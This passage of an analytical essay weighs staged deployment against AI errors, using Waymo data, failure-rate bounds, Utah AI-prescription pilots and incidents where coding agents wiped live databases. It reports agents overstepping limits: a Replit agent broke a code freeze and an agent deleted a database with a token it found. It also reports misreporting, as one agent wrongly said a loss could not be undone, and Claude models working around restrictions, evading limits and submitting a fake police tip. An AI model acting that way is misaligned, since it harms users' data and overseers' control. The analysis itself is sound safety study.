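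Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Fortune reported the analysis that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In its published method, the company estimates the human figure from police crash records and traffic volumes in the places it serves. It adjusts for where its own cars drive, because some districts are more dangerous than others, and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

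An effect of that size isn't luck. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles, Waymo's cars had 180, and chance would move that count by only about 26 either way. The human figure is less certain. Waymo has to report its injury crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, so outsiders can check its count, but the human figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes, and the company making that estimate has an interest in the result. If people would really have had a third fewer crashes than it estimated, the reduction would be 73 percent instead of 82, still a large reduction.

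Driverless cars are good evidence for DeepMind's view about frequent, small harm. Engineers put a machine-learning system on unpredictable public roads and made it considerably safer than human drivers, using mostly familiar methods. This is not direct evidence about severe harm, because almost any single driving error can at worst cause the kind of crash that already happens every day.

### What the stages missed

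On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department found the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The order covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and regular service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company can't use empty cars to work on the problem there either.

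Waymo attributed the halt to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*, 2026) and said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. It then stopped freeway rides in every other state too, which the order did not require.

Staged deployment arguably worked here, since the harmless errors came before any harmful one, a regulator noticed them, and the company went back to the streets where its record is good. But this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides, so the first halt had not been enough. Road works are also among the first hazards anyone would list. Waymo's cars had driven past them for years on city streets, but that experience evidently did not carry over to freeways (a mild case of distribution shift).

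Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them. A recall means that the fault was already in cars on public roads when the company identified it. Because the cars share software, one fault can affect all of them, but the company can also correct it in every car with a single repair, which is not possible with human drivers.

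A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a failure that could only happen with many driverless cars on the road. A fire at an electrical substation knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at about the same time. Waymo suspended its service. A few days later it explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the decision. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

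Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 30, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are standing in traffic. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation rule out of caution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars. The rule was sensible for one car at a dark junction, but it failed because the whole fleet followed it at once.

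Something similar happened on a small scale in Phoenix in December 2023, when a Waymo car hit a pickup truck being towed backwards at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Two human drivers might both have made that error, but nobody would have expected the second to make it just because the first had.

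None of this comes near severe harm. At worst, a shared fault in a fleet of this size could plausibly cause many crashes in one day, which would be a national scandal but still fall short of DeepMind's threshold. The power cut is more relevant to severe harm than any single crash because many copies of one system failed together, and an AI mistake would probably have to work that way to do very large-scale damage.

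### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has run n times without a failure. Suppose also that every run has the same unknown probability p of failing, and that the runs are independent of one another. The probability of a perfect record is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

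p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record alone can't establish that.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

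Waymo had covered roughly that distance by June 2026, but it can't claim the result, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Although nobody would blame the Waymo, a fair comparison has to count such deaths, because the human death rate also includes crashes that some of the drivers involved could not have prevented. With one death on the record, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance required rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate even to within 20 percent would take nearly 100 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

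Aviation has a far stricter target, which is that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 800 years for a thousand aircraft each flying ten hours a day.

When a system's failures would be too rare to measure directly, aviation engineers test components that fail often enough to measure, then combine them. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and 300,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to bound each channel's failure rate. This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, and two channels that run the same faulty program will fail together.

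The derivation also assumes that p stays the same from run to run, but p changes because the purpose of staged deployment is to change the system whenever it fails. Strictly, every update starts a new count. If Waymo's 270 million miles were spread evenly over a hypothetical 20 versions of the software, each version would have 13.5 million miles. A version with no deaths would have an upper bound of 22 deaths per 100 million miles, about twenty times the human rate.

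After an update, developers can still draw on earlier evidence, because most of the software is unchanged and they can run the new version through recordings of old situations. They can also look at injuries, which are much more common than deaths. If injuries fall by four-fifths and deaths have mostly the same causes, deaths have probably fallen too. These arguments are sensible, but they depend on how similar the two versions or the two kinds of crash are, which no number of miles driven can show.

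Changed conditions cause the same problem. A clean record in Phoenix bounds the failure rate only for the mix of weather and traffic that the cars met there. Counting miles also overstates the number of independent trials. A citywide power cut is one trial of how a fleet copes, however many cars are on the road. Two power cuts without trouble therefore give hardly any information about the failure rate, since the exact formula still puts its upper bound at 78 percent.

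Because of these limits, a good record is only weak evidence that an AI system will not cause severe harm. Suppose the public would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that some AI system causes a disaster affecting all of humanity, though most people would surely want better odds. Supporting that figure from the record alone would take 3,000 years without such a disaster. Running a thousand copies for three years would not be equivalent, because the copies share their faults. Any reasons to believe that AI mistakes will not cause severe harm therefore have to come mostly from other sources.

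### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company for twelve months while the state monitors the results. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the office added three pilots to the programme in October 2026, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health runs the acne pilot and says it is the first in the United States in which a state regulator has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions.

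An adult patient fills in a questionnaire on a phone and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The company's plan, which ABC News describes in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
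2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed up to a human.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

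This is a careful design, but by the 3/n rule we can conclude little from these numbers. If the first 100 prescriptions are all free of serious error, the error rate could still be about 3 percent. After 500 clean cases, it could be about 0.6 percent, or 60 bad prescriptions for every 10,000 patients. The agreement requirement is weaker still. If physicians agree with the AI in exactly 95 cases out of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10 percent, although physicians also disagree with one another and not every disagreement is an error.

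The third stage is good at catching errors that patients notice, because a physician looks at every reported side effect, but it is much worse at catching errors that cause no obvious reaction. If the AI writes one such prescription a month, and each has a one in ten chance of being sampled for review, there is a 28 percent chance that reviewers will see none of them in a year.

The list of permitted drugs protects patients most. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Oral isotretinoin, a standard drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. Software limited to topical treatments will never prescribe it to a pregnant woman, however badly it misreads her answers. The list is a simple shield that blocks every choice outside a fixed safe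 set. From the first patient, it limits how much harm an error can do, whereas the reviews put a loose limit on how often the AI makes errors.

Two other companies in Utah's programme offer a comparison with Nolla. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written for any of 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 percent after that, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains. Legion's chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives its thresholds as more than 98 percent agreement over the first 250 requests, then 99 percent over the next 1,000, which clinicians review afterwards.

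| Company | What the AI may prescribe | Cases a clinician checks before release | Upper bound on the error rate if all of those are clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nolla | New topical treatments for acne | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic | Renewals of 191 common drugs | 250 in each drug class | 1.2% in each class |
| Legion | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | 250 | 1.2% |

Doctronic's pilot is riskier than Nolla's, even though it would offer better evidence of safety if judged by these bounds alone. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) notes that Doctronic's list includes antidepressants, hormones and blood thinners, and a wrong decision about a blood thinner can cause a fatal haemorrhage. An error rate of 1.2 percent would be tolerable for a mild skin cream but alarming for a blood thinner. Counting each drug class separately is a good precaution, since 250 correct decisions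 about cholesterol pills are poor evidence that the software is safe with blood thinners.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot. It argued that each refill calls for clinical reassessment, because doses need adjusting and side effects or new drug interactions may have appeared, and that without reassessment patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were approving every renewal in the first phase, that reviewers score any disagreement with the AI for risk, and that the AI would have to prove consistently safe before the next phase began.

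That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because some of what a clinician needs to know may never reach the record, as in DeepMind's hospital example. A patient on an anticlotting drug might start taking aspirin every day and tell only a nurse. If the AI approves the renewal, a reviewing physician looking at the same screen will probably approve it too, and the pilot will record another case of agreement. This kind of review is a good test of whether the AI reasons like a doctor with the same information, but it can't reveal what both of them are missing unless the reviewer talks to the patient.

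Utah's officials considered part of this problem. In May 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the state should make the Doctronic pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. It compared the advantages of access with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription, and it listed the choice of permitted drugs among the factors that lower the risk. Access would presumably catch some errors, but it would not reveal the aspirin, because nobody recorded it.

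A slow, fully supervised rollout can also harm patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle has a commercial interest in that figure, but delay does harm if even a small part of the problem comes from difficulty getting renewals. To keep companies' incentives sound, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla bars the company from disclaiming legal liability for medical harm that its AI's outputs cause and from suggesting that the state endorses the product.

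All of these harms are far less serious than the severe kind. If Doctronic's software repeated an error for every patient on one drug, the error might injure many people before anyone noticed the pattern, but the harm would be limited to patients in one state and to the effects of that drug.

### When small failures give warning

DeepMind's plan rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harm but still recommends staged deployment against severe mistakes. Shah and colleagues could fairly say that the two methods differ in when the safety work happens. Under "observe and mitigate", most of it follows the first problems. In their staged deployment, the developer first makes the system as robust as it can, then uses the stages to check the result. Utah's pilots are closer to staged deployment, since the restricted drug list was in place before the first patient. But if this defence is right,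 most of the safety comes from the precautions, and the stages can rule out only errors frequent enough to show up in them.

A better reply is that AI abilities grow gradually, so small failures should appear before large ones and warn of them. Elsewhere in the plan, Shah and colleagues assume that general abilities will not jump far unless the resources for AI, such as computing power and research effort, jump as well. They cite Owen (2024), who found that overall scores on two broad sets of tests were predictable to within 20 percentage points when training compute grew tenfold. Shah and colleagues also searched for tasks on which models had leapt from chance-level performance to above 90 percent. They found only a few, such as one set of arithmetic word problems, and those leaps came with roughly a tenfold increase in compute. If this pattern holds, a system about to be given a dangerous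 job will differ only somewhat from one that has already done a less dangerous job, and the earlier system's errors will be a fair guide to the new one's.

The reply works well for driving. The cars that entered closed freeway lanes hit nobody, but the same error on another night could have killed a road worker. The small failure had the same cause as the large one, was more common, and came first.

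The power cut is harder to fit into this pattern. Waymo's fleet had grown gradually and so, presumably, had the software's abilities. The problem was the number of requests, not how any one car handled a dark signal, so thousands of successful crossings gave no hint of it. In the example where staff answer 20 requests a minute, a fleet that sends 19 looks fine, but one that sends 25 blocks the streets. The fleet's gradual growth therefore led to an abrupt failure. A smaller fleet might have given a mild warning, but only if the lights had gone out across the city when it was just the right size. Staged deployment tests a system only under the conditions that occur during each stage, which usually don't include rare ones.

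Even on DeepMind's evidence, gradual progress can still bring some surprises. Near the top of a scale, a gain of 20 percentage points can cut failures from one in four to one in twenty, which could easily decide whether people hand a dangerous job to a model. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody outside the laboratory might find a new way to get much more out of a model already in use. Users everywhere would then have abilities that no safety test had covered, without any intermediate stage.

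Some disasters, like the ignited atmosphere in Byrnes's bomb example, have no smaller version that could serve as a warning. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to rule that danger out by calculation, and Shah and colleagues cite their work as an example of the precaution that severe harm requires. There may also be no warning before an AI system unknowingly designs a dangerous new substance, if its earlier designs were all harmless. The plan's warning about "observe and mitigate" applies fully to staged deployment for mistakes of this kind.

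The reply also has a problem with time. Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress is gradual relative to the resources put in, but they deliberately don't assume it is gradual over calendar time, because they think AI may come to speed up its own development. Small failures would then still precede large ones, but perhaps only by weeks. Waymo's public freeway service was a year old when California stopped it. If the company had been replacing its software every few months with something far more capable, and giving it more to do each time, the version that drove into the construction zones might have been retired before anyone worked out what was wrong with it.

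## Coding agents that damaged live systems

A coding agent, meaning an AI agent that writes and runs software, can get access to a company's live database on its first day of use, whereas a driverless car company tests its software for years before it carries passengers in a new city. A person or an agent can erase such a database with one command. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts other firms' code, deleted files from the company's main database server, thinking it was the spare. Several kinds of backup turned out not to work, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of its customers' data.

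Engineers have four standard controls against this kind of error. Least privilege limits what a person or program can reach. Separate environments keep the live system ("production") apart from the copies where people test changes ("development" or "staging"). Offline backups survive damage to the live system because it can't reach them. A confirmation step or delay gives people a chance to stop an irreversible command before it takes effect. Between July 2025 and July 2026, agents wiped three live databases that lacked some of these controls, and in October 2026 a newspaper's sources blamed an agent for a fourth loss. None of the four losses came close to causing severe harm.

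### A code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's agent, which writes software from plain-language descriptions. He posted about the project on X as he went. After just over a week, he imposed a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission.

The agent then misread an empty query result as a fault and ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and that the deletion could not be undone. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have been permanent.

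Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began giving projects a development database separate from the live one, which programmers have considered good practice for decades. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted PocketOS's live database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the side of Railway, which hosted the database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

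1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a way to do this and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
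4. The agent used the token to send Railway a single delete command. Railway's interface for programs carried out the command at once, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live data. Its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newer data still seemed lost. Railway later recovered all of it, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The company keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre.

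Reports differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deleted the database, and then looked for the backups to delete them too. Smith drew on an interview with Archit Lohokare, whose company sells protection for such keys. Crane and Abdelwahab, who were on opposite sides of the dispute over blame, both print the same command, which goes to Railway with a Railway token, so the AWS version is almost certainly wrong. The agent didn't search for the backups either, because one command deleted everything. This correction matters because an agent that searched for backups to delete would look much more like a saboteur.

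Crane wrote that every Railway token can do everything, but Abdelwahab says that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed. The narrower tokens only partly answer Crane's complaint, because they mainly limit where a program can act, and he wanted to limit what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's domains would presumably have to work in the live environment, where it might still have been able to delete the database.

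### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. One Prisma command compares two versions of a structure using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it can empty and rebuild. The agent gave the command the address of the live database to use as the shadow database.

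Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from out-of-date instructions. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old instructions did not include them. Within minutes the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Part of the data was recovered from backups and other surviving copies.

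This is the clearest mistake of the four. A confirmation step that looked only for obviously dangerous commands, such as "drop" or "truncate", might have let this command through, because its stated purpose was to compare. A separate test database would have made the same error harmless, even if nobody had foreseen it.

### A missing television season

The facts of the Swedish case are less certain. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the final edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, had disappeared weeks before its premiere on 22 November. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) says the newspaper's sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server.

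Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster TV4, denied that an AI agent had acted independently. She blamed human error and a backup that didn't work. Her denial could be true if somebody had instructed an agent badly or if no agent was involved, so the case is weak evidence about AI. It is good evidence about the risk of untested backups. The raw footage survives, but the editors have to cut the season again from scratch, and TV4 has moved the premiere to next year.

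| Case | What the agent's user told it | What it wrongly believed | Missing control | Effect the control would have had | What people recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing without permission | That an empty result was a fault to fix, and later that rollback was impossible | Separate live and development databases | Prevented the loss | The data, by rollback |
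| PocketOS, April 2026 | Do a routine staging task, don't guess, and run no destructive commands without a request | That the deletion would affect only staging | A token without power to delete; a delay on deletion; backups outside the volume | The token would have prevented the loss; the other two would have limited it | All the data, after an interim restore from an old backup |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Rework some pages and fix database problems | That the live database could serve as a scratch copy | A separate test database | Prevented the loss | Part of the data |
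| Swedish television season, October 2026 | Not public | Not public | A working backup | Limited the loss | Raw footage, but not the edit |

A confirmation step would have helped PocketOS only if the agent could not have completed it itself. Crane asks for such a step, for example approval by text message. Railway chose a delay instead, and deletions through its API now wait 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did. The delay gives the owner two days to notice a mistaken deletion, whatever the agent's reasons for it, but doesn't stop the agent from making the error.

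### Disobedience and error

Two of these agents broke, or came close to breaking, their instructions, so "mistake" may be the wrong word for what they did. Replit's agent is the clearer case because Lemkin's order to change nothing left little room for misunderstanding. He also complained that the agent had filled a database with invented people after he had repeatedly told it, in capital letters, not to make up data.

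DeepMind's scheme depends on whether the system knew it would cause harm, not on whether it knew it was breaking an order. If Replit's agent believed the database was already empty, it may have expected the command to destroy nothing. It would then have knowingly disobeyed the freeze without knowing it would do damage. To prevent a repeat, a company has to address both the disobedience and the false belief, because better information about the database would have corrected the belief without making the agent respect the freeze.

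When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it is poor evidence of what happened inside the model, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the conversation. DeepMind's test would require researchers to look for signs in the model's internal activity that it had identified the volume as live. Without such evidence, the agent's account of its guess is plausible but unconfirmed.

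One of the rules the agent quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule covered the deletion only in spirit. Crane concludes that written rules of this kind are advice, and that enforcement has to come from the systems that carry out the agent's commands.

Even enforced limits can fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user told the agent to run nothing, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in the part of the product that was supposed to restrict the agent.

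### How long errors go unnoticed

Safety engineers can learn from an incident only after somebody notices it. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of losing his database, and the Opus 5 agent reported its own error within minutes. People can take far longer to notice errors that affect outsiders or have no visible effect.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases from tests and internal work. Anthropic's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", which Fortune's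 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains as working around a restriction when a task can't be completed as given. A model that does this has usually noticed the restriction, so much of the behaviour is closer to misalignment than to mistakes.

The form submissions are harder to classify. In one test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Claude submitted several because it mistakenly expected another confirmation page, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

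The best-known case happened on 18 July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form as an invented witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

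Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing only example content. If so, the model confused practice with reality, as the Opus 5 agent did with its scratch database, and the written rule again did not cover what happened.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody read it. Anthropic found it in its own records on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, after 81 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Novaknown, part of the delay arose because Anthropic, which had started reviewing old test records in July, began with cybersecurity tests and left the supposedly low-risk ones until last. That order was reasonable. The spam filter also made early detection less likely, because the detectives, who were the people most likely to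 complain about the false tip, never saw it.

A second case shows why the delay mattered. Claude also submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when the error was discovered. The May application was the kind of harmless near miss that safety engineers hope to learn from. If someone had noticed it that month, Anthropic could have changed the test before Claude submitted the other 19.

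A more serious incident took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One of the four cases happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August, because a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out.

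No human staff could read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so a company that runs agents on this scale needs AI to find out what they did. That weakens the argument for staged deployment, because small failures may well come before large ones but give no warning if they go undetected. Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access for all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This restored a separation that the tests had lacked, so Anthropic was not relying on faster detection alone.

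### Known controls, often missing

Someone who shares DeepMind's view can point out that every control in the table predates AI agents. The GitLab engineer made almost the same error as the PocketOS agent, and the same precautions would have helped both companies. Replit and Railway each announced a fix within days, and neither fix required an advance in AI research. Railway kept offsite copies in case of fires and hardware failures, and those copies also let a customer recover from an AI error.

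Those who disagree point out that the controls were familiar. Before the incident, Railway already delayed deletions made through its website, and Abdelwahab had published an explanation of how the delay worked. The API had no delay because most of its users were scripts that did exactly what their programmers had written.

Railway also had an earlier warning. In its support thread *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume that had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through this interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The reply was correct, but it treated the hazard as a documented feature. On 23 April, the day before the PocketOS deletion, Railway was promoting a new connection for AI agents, according to Crane. Not every firm that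 let agents near live data had learned from the Replit incident nine months earlier.

People who build agents have a lasting reason to leave controls out. Lohokare told Smith that excessive permissions are close to a default, because builders would rather grant broad access at the start than see the agent stall later. In one example he gave, an agent told to create a sample database for testing found a login key, copied real customers' personal data from a live server and put it where the whole team could see it. Lohokare sells a remedy for this problem, so he has an interest in calling it common, but his explanation fits what happened at PocketOS. Speed adds to the problem, because nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds.

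These incidents can't show how often companies leave out ordinary controls, because almost all published cases come from places where a control was missing. If a narrow permission blocks an agent's delete command, the developer may carry on without reporting it. The incidents are good evidence that ordinary controls work on AI mistakes, but they refute any assumption that firms will apply those controls simply because they exist. DeepMind's argument depends on the controls working and on firms applying them. Failure to apply them is tolerable for everyday data loss, because the firms that suffer it have every reason to add the controls afterwards. In an extreme-stakes setting, the controls would have to be in place before the first error.

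### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose pessimism Leveson and her colleagues criticised, would have expected such accidents even from careful companies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified technologies by how much their parts interact in unforeseen ways (interactive complexity) and how little slack there is between steps (tight coupling).

A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but so loosely coupled that a problem in one department seldom disrupts the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a valve stuck open while an indicator light made it look closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread the state of the reactor. Perrow used "normal" to mean built into the system, and he thought normal accidents could still be rare.

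The PocketOS deletion partly fits this pattern. A password for web domains turned out to open a database, and a task in staging destroyed live data in seconds. But people could have foreseen these connections. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and its staff knew that the interface for programs had no delay. The 48-hour rule then loosened the coupling, the sort of remedy Leveson and her colleagues recommend. Perrow's theory describes the accident well, but the accident gives little support to his view that such accidents are inevitable.

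His theory may fit future accidents better. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about the reliability of software systems, predicted such accidents in August 2026 in Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He was responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that AI agents should respond first when software breaks and call a human only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but the agents need permission to act without approval if they are to repair anything.

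He worries that agents will face a breakdown they can't fix and won't recognise that they can't fix it. They would keep attempting repairs and making things worse. When people stepped in, they would have to understand the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs, and agents that may still be making changes. He compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which automation behaved in ways that the pilots didn't expect. One reader of his post cited Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Its staff made the losses worse while trying to stop them.

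Knight Capital shows that people can make a breakdown worse without AI. The same reader conceded that fast agents might sometimes save a system that human responders could not. Another reader commented that an agent that keeps restarting a failing service may hide the underlying fault, so uptime looks excellent until the fault grows too large to hide. That possibility is more troubling for learning from incidents. Hochstein has no data on how often this will happen, and his post is a forecast about companies' computer systems. Its relevance to severe harm depends on what those systems control.

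In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) says governments and firms should assume that "normal AI accidents" will be a permanent part of life. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had mature governance for autonomous agents. Jackson recommends resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, and compares competition in AI to a marathon, in which a country that adopts AI later but loses less to accidents could overtake the early leader. Better recovery would then be worth paying for on commercial grounds alone, and companies would have a reason to install the controls they now leave out.

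Jackson's view of scale is close to DeepMind's. Jackson and a colleague had earlier worked out scenarios for AI accidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, and the new paper places all of them well below national or global catastrophe. That ceiling comes partly from the method, because the scenarios draw on analogies with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters that have already happened. Resilience is also a limited answer to severe harm. PocketOS, for example, recovered because a copy of what it had lost still existed.

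### What would make such an error severe

If Railway had handed its own maintenance to an agent with authority over every customer's volumes and all the offsite copies, the same nine-second error could have ruined many companies at once. Even this would probably not count as severe harm. For comparison, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most of the computers were running again within about a week.

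An agent's error would cause severe harm only if it damaged something that people can't restore from a copy and can't do without for long, and if it spread or recurred in many places faster than anyone could cut the agent off. Agents that operated power grids or chemical plants across several countries might meet those conditions if they shared one false belief, such as the PocketOS agent's belief that its command would reach only a test system. A 48-hour delay would not help a grid operator, who has to balance supply and demand every second, and a backup can't restore a burnt-out transformer.

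## Whether more capable models make fewer and more predictable mistakes

The controls that PocketOS lacked would have limited the damage whether or not its agent had the facts right. DeepMind's first remedy is a more capable model, which is meant to get fewer facts wrong.

Researchers usually measure capability as the share of tasks a model gets right. Safety engineers also need to know whether the model will get the same task right again, whether anything will warn them of an error, and how bad the error could be. If these properties improve along with accuracy, DeepMind's remedy needs little added to it. Otherwise, somebody has to work on them separately.

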